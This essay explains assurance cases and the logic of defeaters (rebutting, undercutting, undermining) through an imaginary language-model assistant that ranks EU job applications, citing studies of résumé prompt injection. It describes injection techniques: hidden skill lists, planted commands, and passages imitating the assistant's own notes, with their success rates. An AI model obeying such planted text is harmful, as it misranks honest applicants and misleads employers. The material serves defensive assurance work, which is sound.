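# Technical and Legal Defeaters in Assurance Cases for AI Robustness

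## What does an assurance case for a model's robustness say?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. When the property is safety, the argument is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The practice later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their policies for their most capable AI models.

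A defeater is a specific reason to doubt the argument in an assurance case. For example, researchers might publish an attack that the developer's tests left out, or a court might interpret a legal duty more strictly than the developer's lawyers did. Which part of the argument a defeater undermines depends on how the argument is structured.

Testing alone can take too long to show that a system's failures are rare enough. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that if a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the odds that it will run another *n* hours without failing are about even. A commercial aircraft may suffer a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flying hours, so tests alone would have to last around 115,000 years. Aircraft makers therefore argue from their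 understanding of the design as well as from tests. Nobody understands the inside of a language model that well, so its developers rely more on testing. But a test report does not establish how closely the tests resemble real use, what failure rate is tolerable, or whether that rate is lawful. The developer has to answer those questions in writing in an assurance case.

### Robustness, and an example

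Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving as intended when its inputs are unusual or adversarial. An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen to mislead the system. The intent behind an input can be hard to judge, and *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to any input that may lead to output the developers did not intend. The paper also refers to "technical or legal defeaters" without defining them. A guardrail is a measure before, inside or after the model that blocks or limits harmful inputs and outputs, such as a filter that strips invisible text from a document before the model reads it.

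These definitions leave open what a particular robustness claim means. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's. Whoever writes a case has to specify which inputs the claim covers and what would count as a failure.

Consider an imaginary product, a language-model assistant that ranks job applications for employers in the European Union. Applicants may plant text in their files to push themselves up the list. The developer wants to release the assistant and makes three claims:

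- **C0:** The assistant's robustness is adequate and lawful for deployment.
- **C1:** Manipulation changes the ranking in at most 1% of manipulated applications.
- **C2:** This level of robustness meets Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the article that demands protection from adversarial attacks.

The evidence is a test in which the developer manipulated 1,000 applications and found no changed ranking.

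Some job applicants already hide injected text in their résumés. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports such text in about 1% of 196,682 résumés from the recruitment-software company hireEZ. One author works at hireEZ, which also uses the paper's detectors, so an outside replication would be welcome. More than 90% of the injected passages contained no instruction to the model, only extra content such as a list of skills in letters the colour of the page.

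Text planted in a résumé can also raise its ranking. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, added one sentence to one of ten equally good résumés and had a model rank all ten for an IT support job. The altered résumé rose in 7.4% to 86.2% of rounds, depending on the model and the sentence. The study used one job description and two older models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for other products. They do suggest that a promised ceiling of 1% would be hard to meet.

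### How the parts fit together

A claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false. C0 is the top claim, which the whole case is meant to establish. Top claims are usually too vague for evidence to support or refute directly, so authors break them into subclaims until, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) puts it, evidence can support or refute the last ones. C1 is precise enough for that. C2 is also precise, but the test report cannot support it alone. Someone also has to read Article 15 and argue that a rate of 1% satisfies it.

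An assurance case needs a reasoning step that connects the evidence to the claim. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) splits this step in two. A "measured claim" records what the evidence is, here that the ranking changed in none of 1,000 manipulated test applications. A "useful claim" records what the evidence means, here C1. To get from the first to the second, the developer needs a side-claim, which is an extra premise that makes the step hold. Here the side-claim is that the test applications resemble the manipulated applications the assistant will receive. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a successful emergency shutdown drill counts as evidence only together with a side-claim that the drill was representative of real conditions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that authors often omit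 side-claims for brevity, though a real case would need them.

The side-claim matters more here than the number of tests. Suppose that the true rate of changed rankings were exactly 1%. The probability of seeing none in 1,000 independent tests would then be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. Put the other way round, 1,000 clean tests support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.3%. C1 asks for much less than that. (It does not promise a clean record. By the even-odds rule above, the next 1,000 manipulated applications are about as likely as not to include a changed ranking.)

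All of this holds only if the developer drew the test cases at random from the manipulations that real applicants use. Bloomfield and Rushby call statistical testing very demanding for this reason, and add that the testers must judge each result correctly and that the future must resemble the past. A thousand variations on one manipulation provide little more evidence than a single test. A test set consisting of commands to rank the applicant first would miss the approach that Zhang and colleagues found in more than 90% of cases.

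Judging a result correctly is also hard. *ResumeShield* (2026), a public benchmark for this kind of attack, counts an attack as successful only if the screening outcome changed, which is close to what C1 requires. But rankings may also change by chance. In one of the mixed pools that Baxi and colleagues tested, less experienced candidates who praised themselves rose in 6.8% of rounds, though their average position barely changed. Some of those rises look like noise, so C1 needs a definition of "changes the ranking" that separates noise from manipulation.

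Two further parts, context and assumptions, set the conditions under which a claim holds. Context limits the claim to a particular version of the assistant and to certain kinds of job, languages and ways of planting text. It should probably also cover how many applicants cheat at once, because Baxi and colleagues found that, for DeepSeek-V3.2 and equally good résumés, the advantage of injecting text almost vanished once about 80% of the pool had done it. An assumption is a statement the author makes without support. For example, the developer might assume that applicants cannot try out the assistant before they apply, as Zhang and colleagues assume of real applicants.

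### Two ways to draw it

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing such arguments, came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British non-profit body, now maintains its definition, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Rectangles represent claims (called goals), parallelograms represent reasoning steps (strategies), and circles represent references to evidence (solutions). Lines with solid arrowheads show support, and lines with hollow arrowheads show context. One goal may support several others, so the diagram is not strictly a tree, though people call it one. The rules forbid only loops, so that no claim can support itself. SCSC acknowledges that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

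Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) uses only the three elements in its name, and authors can write context into the claim itself. Adelard, which originated the notation, treats the argument element as optional in its web page *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. An author may link a claim directly to whatever supports it if the audience will understand the step without an argument. Feakins and colleagues are stricter, and criticize a published AI case for placing evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. The stricter practice seems right for C1, because most of the doubt is about the step from the test to the claim.

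| Part | In GSN | In CAE | In the job-application case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | Claim | C0, C1 and C2 |
| Reasoning step | Strategy | Argument, often with a side-claim | From the test result to C1, given representative tests |
| Evidence | Solution | Evidence | Report on 1,000 manipulated applications |
| Context | Context | Text within the claim | Version of the assistant, types of job, ways of planting text |
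| Assumption | Assumption | Claim without justification | Applicants cannot try out the assistant first |

### Three claims behind one sentence

A developer who calls a system "robust enough to deploy" is usually making three claims at once:

1. The system withstands a stated class of attacks to a stated degree.
2. That degree is adequate for the system's use.
3. That degree meets the law.

C1 covers resistance to attack and C2 covers the law. Adequacy has no numbered claim and is easy to overlook. Bloomfield and Rushby want the subclaims and side-claim together to entail the claim above them. C1 and C2 alone do not entail C0, so the developer still needs a side-claim that a rate of 1% is good enough for ranking job applicants.

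Suppose that 1% of applications contain planted text, as in the hireEZ data, and that 1% of those change a ranking. Manipulation then succeeds in one application in 10,000. Whether that rate is acceptable depends partly on how the employer uses the ranking. An employer whose staff read every application anyway may not mind, but one who rejects everyone below tenth place unread has more reason to worry, and so does the honest applicant in eleventh. The rate also doesn't measure how far a candidate moves. When Baxi and colleagues mixed candidates with five and ten years' experience and planted a direct order to the model in one résumé, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved the less experienced candidates up by an average of 6.5 places in a pool of ten. A system could therefore satisfy C1 and still put the weakest candidate first on the rare occasions when it failed.

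The legal claim needs separate support because a test cannot establish what Article 15 requires. If a new test put the true rate at 4%, C1 would be false, but a rate of 1% might still have satisfied the Act. Or C1 may be true while a regulator expects a lower rate or a different kind of proof. Engineers can answer for C1 and lawyers for C2. Adequacy is a judgement about who bears the consequences of a mistake, and that judgement can easily be left without anyone responsible for it.

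### Why the case is provisional

Feakins and colleagues insist that a safety case should cover a system's whole life, from early development to decommissioning, and they criticise AI developers for treating it mainly as a justification at the moment of release. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a trial case for a coding agent that is explicitly limited to one stage, a decision on whether to fund further work. The paper argues only that someone could make the case for safe deployment once the planned controls and evidence exist, not that the agent is already safe to deploy.

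C0 is a stronger claim, but it becomes less reliable from the day the developer signs it. Applicants learn new tricks and have good reason to drop those that no longer work. *ResumeShield* covers nine techniques for concealing text and includes an attacker who adapts to the defence. A developer who had tested only white text on a white page would have to reconsider how strongly the 1,000 clean results still support C0. The amount of cheating also changes. Zhang and colleagues report that the share of injected résumés spiked in 2024 and fell slightly in the most recent year, while the absolute number kept growing, although their abstract describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years.

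The assistant and its use can change too. An employer may start using it for a kind of job the tests didn't cover, or stop reading the applications at the bottom of the list. If the assistant runs on another company's model, that company may update the model without notice. Lee and colleagues point out that the developer can then no longer assume that the tested configuration is the one in use. Under GSN's rules, context attached to a claim applies to the entire argument beneath it. If the developer recorded the old model version or use as context for C0, a change to it therefore puts every claim in the case in question.

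Legislators may amend an act, a regulator may issue guidance, or a court may settle what a vague word requires. Any of these changes to the duties can leave C2 without support, even if the assistant is unchanged and C1 remains true.

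## What counts as a defeater?

Lawyers had the idea of a defeater before engineers did. In property law, an interest in land is defeasible if a later event can end it. For example, if a donor gives a school a field for as long as the school teaches there, the school loses the field when the teaching stops. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart applied the word more widely in a 1949 paper (John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* dates it to 1948). Contracts were one of his examples. An offer and an acceptance normally make a contract, unless one party was under age or the bargain was illegal.

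The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes how Stephen Toulmin built on Hart's observations in his theory of argument. Safety engineers later adapted Toulmin's notation, and many of them still begin a defeater with "unless".

A defeater in an assurance case may challenge a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning, and what the developer has to do about it depends on which of these it challenges.

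### Rebutting and undercutting

Pollock calls an argument defeasible if new information can oblige us to give up its conclusion without giving up its premises. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, concludes that all swans are white. Then Herbert, an ornithologist, says that some are not. His statement casts no doubt on the earlier sightings, but it is a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe that a conclusion is false.

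Simon, whom we also trust, now tells us that Herbert is incompetent. His remark is an undercutting defeater, a reason to think that the support offered does not establish the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. Simon does not deny that Herbert said it, or give us any reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident.

C1, the claim that manipulation changes the ranking in at most 1% of manipulated applications, can also be rebutted or undercut. Suppose outside researchers plant text in 500 applications, copying a random sample of real applicants' manipulations, and the ranking changes in 20. That 4% rate is a reason to believe C1 is false, so the result is a rebutting defeater. Suppose instead someone notices that all 1,000 of the developer's test applications contained commands to the model, whereas real applicants who plant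 text mostly plant lists of skills. This doesn't show how the assistant handles such lists, so C1 may well be true, but the test doesn't establish it. The mismatch is therefore an undercutting defeater.

*Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) formally defines rebutting and undercutting defeaters. If P is a reason for believing Q, a rebutting defeater is a reason for denying Q, and an undercutting defeater is a reason for denying that P would be true only if Q were true. In the developer's case, P is the clean test result and Q is C1, so a reviewer can look for undercutting defeaters by asking whether the test would have come out clean even if C1 were false.

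Pollock also points out that rebutting works in both directions and undercutting does not. If the outside researchers' 4% is a reason to doubt C1, the developer's clean test is equally a reason to doubt the 4%. Pollock thinks that when two equally reliable people disagree about whether it is raining, we should believe neither until we know more, and the same seems right for two equally good tests. An undercutting defeater creates no such standoff. If the objection is that the developer's tests omitted lists of skills, running another 1,000 of the old tests would have no bearing on it.

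A rebutting defeater also counts against C1 however the developer argues for it, whereas an undercutting defeater affects only one argument for C1. If the test were undercut, a developer could still support C1 with a separate argument, such as that a filter removes all invisible text before the model processes the input.

Philosophers have not fully settled how undercutting works. *Undercutting Defeat* (2021) describes Pollock's framework as received wisdom but discusses a challenge from Scott Sturgeon, who argues that an undercutting defeater works only together with beliefs about what the original belief was based on. In Pollock's standard example, an object looks red but is lit by red lamps. On Sturgeon's view, learning about the lamps gives you no reason to drop your belief that the object is red unless you think you formed that belief by looking. This dispute matters less for an assurance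 case, because the developer has written down what each claim rests on.

### Undermining, and a quarrel over words

*Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describes a further type, the undermining defeater, which is a reason to distrust the evidence itself. The paper sets out a method, later called eliminative argumentation, that builds confidence in a claim by looking for reasons to doubt it and removing them one by one.

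They illustrate all three types with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, the conclusion is false (rebutting). If Tweety is a bat, the premise is false (undermining). If Tweety is a chick of a species that flies, the premise is true but the conclusion is uncertain (undercutting). In the story about swans, Simon would have given us an undermining defeater if he had said that Herbert never mentioned swans. For C1, an undermining defeater might be that the test script recorded "ranking unchanged" whenever the assistant timed out.

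Pollock holds that rebutting and undercutting defeaters cover every case, without a separate undermining type. On his view, the fact that Tweety is a bat is a rebutting defeater against the premise. Prakken's *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments* keeps three types, one for each part of an argument that an opponent can dispute: a premise, the conclusion or the inference between them. Three types are more useful to a developer because the remedies differ. For an undermining defeater, someone has to check the records, while an undercutting one may require a new test. If a rebutting defeater holds up, the developer has to change the assistant or the claim.

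The trouble is that authors draw the line between undermining and undercutting in different places. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, a manifesto for stricter assurance cases, recognise only two ways in which a well-formed case can fail. One is evidence that contradicts a claim, which they call a rebutting defeater. The other is evidence too weak to justify the confidence required, and they call this undercutting defeat whether the developer did too little testing or tested the wrong thing. Their example of the wrong thing is a check that someone carried out on a previous version of the system. Yet Goodenough and colleagues list "the reviewed design is not the current design" as undermining. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, do the same with a test of a system other than the one deployed. The same fault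 therefore has two names. (Too few tests is less contentious. Goodenough and colleagues call that undercutting too.)

Much of the disagreement goes away once the evidence is worded exactly. If the report states falsely that the developer tested the current version, the evidence itself is wrong and the defeater is undermining. If it states truthfully that the developer tested last month's version, the evidence is correct but doesn't establish anything about this month's version, so the defeater is undercutting. Explicit side-claims can change the type again. Once the developer has written down that the test applications resemble real manipulated ones, the missing lists of skills are a reason to believe that this side-claim is false, so they are a rebutting defeater of it. Because the type depends on how the author wrote the case as well as on what went wrong, a reviewer should record which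 statement or step the objection concerns and worry less about the label.

Bloomfield and Rushby do offer a way to check for weak evidence, whatever one calls it. They ask how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and they mention a measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim:

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true, and P(e | ¬c) is its probability if the claim is false. A value near zero means the evidence is weak, and a negative value means it counts against the claim. If the developer drew the 1,000 tests fairly, a clean result has a probability of about 0.37 if the true rate is 0.1%, and about 0.00004 if the rate is just over 1%. The measure is then above 0.999. If every test instead used a command that the assistant always ignores, a clean result was certain whether C1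 was true or false, and the measure is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against putting numbers on most evidence, because rough grades such as low, medium and high are enough to reveal the problem.

### Neighbouring terms

A hazard is a condition of the system or its surroundings that could lead to harm, while a defeater concerns the argument. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) write in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* that a defeater is to an argument roughly what a hazard is to a system, and that looking for one sometimes turns up the other. Text planted in job applications is a hazard for the assistant, but it is not by itself a defeater of C1, because the developer knew about it and wrote C1 to account for it. It would defeat a claim that applicants never plant text. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, can give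 the presence of a hazard as an example of a rebutting defeater because the claim in that example is simply that the system is safe.

Whether a system failure defeats a claim depends on what the claim states. C1 allows for some changed rankings, so one changed ranking after release does not contradict it. The same event would contradict a claim that manipulation never succeeds.

A defeater can target an assumption, since assumptions are part of the case. The developer assumed that applicants cannot try out the assistant before they apply. If an employer's careers page lets anyone upload a résumé and see a score, that fact is a defeater of that assumption. Authors often leave assumptions unstated, which makes them harder to attack but no less likely to be wrong.

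Counter-evidence is evidence that contradicts a claim. The outside researchers' log of 20 changed rankings is counter-evidence, and it supports the defeater, which is the statement that the true rate exceeds 1%. It helps to keep the two apart because a defeater may start out with no evidence, though the manifesto treats them as one thing. Bloomfield and colleagues use the term "doubt" for a defeater that nobody has investigated, and they accept one as vague as a feeling that something is missing. Diemert and colleagues say that counter-evidence, such as reports of misbehaviour in field trials, makes a defeater more credible. According to Goodenough, the developer may respond to counter-evidence by fixing the system, narrowing the claim, showing that the reported error was not an error, or carrying on with less confidence.

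In safety engineering, residual risk ordinarily means the risk that remains after all precautions. Bloomfield and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for an unresolved defeater that the developer has accepted, with a justification, as insignificant enough. The 1% of manipulations that C1 permits is part of the claim, so it is not a residual risk in their sense. A suspicion that the tests contained too few applications in Maltese could be one, if the developer writes down why it hardly matters. Goodenough and colleagues use "residual doubt" more loosely, for any remaining defeater, accepted or not. In their example, engineers have removed four of six reasons to doubt that the markings on a medical device's keypad are clear. The two that remain are that the people who tried the keypad may have been atypical, and that the conditions in which they used it may have been.

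### Hard cases

The objection "unless it doesn't work" only negates the claim it is raised against. Against C1, it would read "unless manipulation changes more than 1% of rankings". Bloomfield and colleagues do accept the bare statement that a claim is false as a defeater, and they give the exact negation of a claim a formal role in some arguments. But they also warn against answering a claim with its denial and then denying that denial, because in classical logic this leads back to the original claim. A bare denial gives no reason to doubt the claim, so it becomes a defeater only when someone adds why the assistant might not work.

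An objection can also be true and serious without affecting the claim. A critic may be right that a 1% success rate is too high, but that objection defeats the side-claim that 1% is good enough, not C1. A complaint that the assistant is slow affects nothing in the case. Bloomfield and colleagues leave it to human judgement whether a defeater affects the statement or step it points to. Their software treats every defeater as if it does, so somebody has to read each objection before attaching it.

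A flaw in the argument can be a defeater even if the model is in fact robust. Suppose the developer repeats the test with lists of skills included and finds that the true rate is 0.2%, so C1 was true all along. The missing lists were still a defeater, because nobody had good grounds for believing C1 when the developer signed the case. Only the case needs repair, although the developer can't know that until the second test is done.

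An attack known only in theory is harder to classify. Suppose researchers publish an argument that a carefully chosen string of characters could push any résumé to the top of a list, but nobody has yet built one that works on this assistant. Goodenough and colleagues concede that in principle one can go on raising doubts forever, but they stop when no further doubt is credible. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the doubt must be one that would change the conclusion. C1 concerns the share of actual manipulations that succeed, and an attack that no applicant uses does not raise that share. The published argument is therefore a weak defeater of C1 today and a good reason to doubt that C1 will stay true. If the developer had claimed that no planted text can change a ranking, a credible argument that such a string exists would be a rebutting defeater, even without a working example.

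### A taxonomy from published cases

Rebutting, undercutting and undermining describe where a defeater strikes the argument, but defeaters can also be sorted by what has gone wrong. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) searched for papers published between 2004 and 2024 that contained both a safety argument and defeaters. They excluded many papers that had part of an assurance case but no defeaters. After they added some of their own arguments about small drones, the material came to six safety arguments from ten papers. Two team members independently gave each distinct defeater a descriptive code, then compared codes and merged those that overlapped, ending with seven categories. The drone examples below are the team's, and the last column applies each category to the job-application assistant.

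| Category | What it covers | Example for a drone | Possible counterpart for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | Faulty reasoning | NASA has certified the drone (NASA does not certify drone airframes) | The model's supplier passed an audit, so the assistant resists manipulation |
| Contextual | Faults, human error, configuration, monitoring, surroundings | Stronger wind than expected drains the battery | An employer uses the assistant for a kind of job outside the tests |
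| Evidence validity | Weak data, metrics or tests, and changes in the data | Tests of the maximum wind speed left out turbulence | The tests left out lists of skills |
| Requirements | Missing, incorrect, ambiguous, outdated or inconsistent requirements | The interference detector cannot detect new forms of wireless communication | C1 sets no limit on how far a candidate may move |
| Structural | No backup, or parts that fail together | A short circuit damages the only transmitter | One model both detects planted text and ranks, so one trick defeats both |
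| Adversarial | Deliberate interference | Someone jams the communications | An applicant hides text in a way the filter misses |
| Uncertainty | Gaps in knowledge, randomness, the wholly unforeseen | Random turbulence makes the drone fail to avoid an obstacle | The assistant ranks the same applications differently on two runs |

For logical fallacies, Gohar and colleagues adopt a list that Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease published in 2006. It has 18 entries in three groups:

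- Relevance (the reasons do not bear on the claim): appeal to improper authority, red herring, drawing the wrong conclusion, using the wrong reasons.
- Acceptability (the premises do not deserve belief): fallacious use of language, arguing in a circle, fallacy of composition, fallacy of division, false dichotomy, faulty analogy, distinction without a difference, pseudo-precision.
- Sufficiency (the reasons are not enough): hasty inductive generalization, arguing from ignorance, omission of key evidence, ignoring the counter-evidence, confusion of necessary and sufficient conditions, gambler's fallacy.

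A reviewer should apply this list with some care. Gohar and colleagues illustrate the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of independent events changes the odds of the next one, with the argument that a drone is safe because it has made 100 flights without trouble. But those flights are evidence. If later flights resemble them, they support a claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3% of flights go wrong. That may be much too weak a claim for a drone, but a weak claim isn't a fallacy, and a reviewer who treated it as one would also have to reject the 1,000 clean tests of the assistant.

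Gohar and colleagues say that defeaters differ from the events that a hazard analysis identifies, because defeaters target weaknesses in the argument. Some of the other examples do not fit this distinction well. "Unless the battery becomes physically detached during flight" describes a possible failure of the drone. It works as a defeater only because the claim that the battery will be adequate for the mission makes no exception for such a failure. The example of a wholly unforeseen defeater is that some unforeseen phenomenon might cause the system to misidentify an obstacle, which is true of every system and gives a reviewer nothing specific to investigate.

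Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small, which they attribute to how few safety cases are public. They also acknowledge that their categories overlap and that a taxonomy built from existing papers may miss new kinds of risk. They tried the taxonomy on their own assurance case, for a system that decides whether a drone may fly, but left tests with other users for later. The "adversarial" category matters most for a robustness case but is the least detailed. Its only sub-type is malicious intent, and they refer readers elsewhere for the many kinds of attack on machine learning.

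None of the seven categories or sub-types that Gohar and colleagues describe covers a change in the law. The nearest is "outdated requirements", but its example is a change in technology. An amended statute could fit there. A court ruling fits less well, since it may change what a requirement means without changing its wording. The omission is weak evidence about how often the law defeats real assurance cases, because engineers wrote the source papers and may not have been looking for legal problems. It matters more if people use the taxonomy as a checklist, as Gohar and colleagues propose. A reviewer who checked C2 this way would not be prompted to ask whether Article 15 still means what the developer's lawyers thought it meant.

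## How is a defeater drawn into the argument, and what does it change?

Drawing a defeater into the argument shows which claims depend on the statement it attacks, which a separate list of objections does not. For example, if the developer's 1,000 tests left out a common kind of manipulation, C1 loses its support, and so does C0 above it, but C2, the claim about Article 15, is unaffected. Safety engineers have developed several ways to draw a defeater into the argument, and Bloomfield and colleagues have also written rules for calculating which claims it affects.

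### Where the doubt goes

Bloomfield and colleagues trace the idea behind eliminative argumentation to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that one could establish a scientific theory by refuting every reason it might be false. In an eliminative argument, each doubt has its own labelled node. The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015), a set of slides on the role of proof in assurance cases, uses such nodes for doubts about claims, evidence and inferences. In the job-application case, a node under C1 might read "unless the tests leave out a trick that applicants use", with the evidence against that doubt beneath it.

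Some companies draw these doubts in GSN. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for safety-critical machines, asks its engineers to argue that a system is unsafe. People tend to find evidence for whatever they set out to show, and the company wants that tendency to work in favour of safety. In *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry*, Casey, Naik and colleagues (2025) applied the method to software that monitors data from a robotic arm used in human spaceflight. One of their defeaters is that too many false alarms may stop operators from taking the software's warnings seriously. They built the argument during development, so the defeaters helped them decide what to evaluate.

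The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) gave GSN its own symbols for objections. The group's accompanying slides, *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), connect the symbols with criticism of bias in safety cases by Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, in 2006. The objection is an ordinary goal or solution. A dashed line with an open arrowhead, called "Challenges", runs from it to its target, which can be any element or line in the diagram, including another challenge. If the objection succeeds, the author draws a cross over the target.

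Since a challenge can end on a line, a reviewer can object to an inference without objecting to the evidence. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that people often challenge valid evidence when their real complaint is about how the author used it. For example, the developer's 1,000 clean results are genuine, so a complaint that they are unrepresentative belongs on the line between the test report and C1. The step up to C0 is harder to challenge because C0 depends on several claims together, and GSN treats their joint support as indivisible. A reviewer who thinks those claims are not enough to support C0 has to insert a strategy node between the claims and C0 and challenge that node.

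GSN also uses "rebut" and "undercut" in its own way. In its guidance on challenges, an objection rebuts if it is a goal with an argument beneath it and undercuts if it is a piece of evidence, whatever the objection is about. A log of changed rankings that contradicted C1 would therefore "undercut" C1 in GSN, although Pollock would call the log grounds for a rebutting defeater. The working group acknowledges that the standard uses the two words differently elsewhere and promises to fix the inconsistency in the next version.

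In Assurance 2.0 a defeater is a red oval that can point to any other node. Each reasoning step is also a node, so a reviewer can object to an inference without pointing at a line. The argument for or against the defeater, called its subcase, goes beneath it, and a defeater without a subcase is a doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues considered giving each step a box for reviewers to tick when satisfied, but decided to treat every step as sound until someone attaches a defeater, because a defeater, unlike an empty box, records what is wrong. The drawback is that an unreviewed case looks the same as one that reviewers have approved.

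### How true, false and unsupported pass upward

Bloomfield and colleagues mark every claim and defeater as true, false or unsupported. A claim is unsupported when the case has neither established it nor shown it to be false. They work out each status from the bottom of the diagram upward.

| Part of the case | Status |
|---|---|
| Assumption that the author has marked and justified | True |
| Claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported |
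| Defeater that the developer has accepted as a residual risk | False |
| Claim that rests on a separate case | The status of that case's top claim, or unsupported if it has none |
| Measured claim (what the evidence is) | True if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
| Useful claim (what the evidence means) | If the measured claim and any side-claims are true: true when the evidence strongly favours the claim, false when it strongly contradicts it, unsupported when it does neither. In all other cases, unsupported |
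| Other claim that needs all its subclaims | True if every subclaim and any side-claim is true, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim that needs only one of its subclaims | True if any side-claim and at least one subclaim are true, otherwise unsupported |
| Target of an ordinary defeater | If the defeater is false, the same as if it were absent. If the defeater is true or unsupported, unsupported |
| Target of an exact defeater | The opposite of the defeater's status, or unsupported if the defeater is unsupported |

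An ordinary defeater that points to a piece of evidence or a reasoning step affects the claim directly above that evidence or step, and overrides any other support the claim has. A new, untested doubt therefore blocks a claim as firmly as one that a month of testing has confirmed. An ordinary defeater can only call its target into question, not make it false.

An exact defeater negates the claim or defeater it points to. The author has to mark it as exact because the software cannot detect whether two English sentences contradict each other. The software then leaves any other argument for that claim or defeater out of the calculation.

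When a subclaim is false, the claim above it becomes unsupported but may still be true. Concluding that the higher claim is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, because "if A then B" does not imply "if not A then not B". For example, C1 may still be true if the developer's tests are unrepresentative. C0 may also be true even if C2 is false, since Article 15 might turn out to require a rate of 0.5% and the assistant might achieve 0.2%.

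As an exception, a false subclaim does make the claim above it false if the subclaims together mean the same as that claim. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this but leave it out of the rules, because their software does not interpret what claims mean. They advise using an exact defeater in such cases.

This omission causes trouble for eliminative argumentation. Consider a newly installed electric light. To argue that the light works, an engineer attaches the exact defeater "the light is faulty" and then refutes the possible faults in the bulb, the switch and the wiring. Any one of these faults would make the defeater true. But according to the printed rule, when all three are false the defeater becomes unsupported, and so does the claim that the light works. This is logically correct, since there might be a fourth kind of fault. To make the defeater false, the engineer also has to establish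 that the list of faults is complete. But taken literally, the rules don't allow the defeater to become false even with that extra premise, so the engineer can never finish the argument.

### The job-application case, step by step

The developer's argument for C1 consists of two claims:

- **M1:** The ranking changed in none of 1,000 manipulated test applications.
- **R1:** The test applications resemble the manipulated applications that the assistant will receive.

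M1 is the measured claim and R1 is the side-claim. C2 rests on an opinion from the developer's lawyers. C0 rests on C1, C2 and a second side-claim, that a rate of 1% is good enough. The developer has entered both side-claims as assumptions, so every claim starts out true.

A reviewer now attaches a defeater, D1, to R1: "The tests leave out a kind of manipulation that makes up at least 1% of manipulated applications." Nobody has investigated this claim, so D1 is unsupported. That is enough to make R1 unsupported, which in turn makes C1 and C0 unsupported. C2 does not depend on R1, so it remains true.

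The developer investigates applications passed on by employers and finds résumés with a hidden passage that imitates the assistant's own notes and gives the applicant a high score. None of the 1,000 tests contained anything like it. The developer plants such passages in 200 applications, and the ranking changes in 60 of them. The employers' files suggest that 2% to 5% of manipulated applications contain such a passage. D1 is now true, but R1, C1 and C0 remain unsupported, as they were before the investigation. An unsupported claim may therefore be waiting for either an investigation or a repair, an ambiguity that Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge. One has to look at the defeater's status to tell which.

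The 30% success rate of the new attacks does not establish that C1 is false. If fake notes appear in 2% to 5% of manipulated applications and work 30% of the time, they change the ranking in 0.6% to 1.5% of them, so the overall rate could be on either side of the 1% ceiling. If the notes had appeared in 20% of manipulated applications, the rate would have been at least 6%, and the developer would have had counter-evidence against C1 itself.

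The developer then repairs the assistant so that it ignores text a human reader cannot see, and runs a new test on 1,000 manipulated applications drawn at random from those that employers have received. The ranking changes in two of them, which supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate of such changes is below about 0.6%. The developer rewrites M1 to record the new result, but D1 is still attached to R1. D1's subcase relied on the tests containing no fake notes, which is no longer true, so D1 is unsupported again. C1 remains blocked even though the assistant is better and the evidence is stronger.

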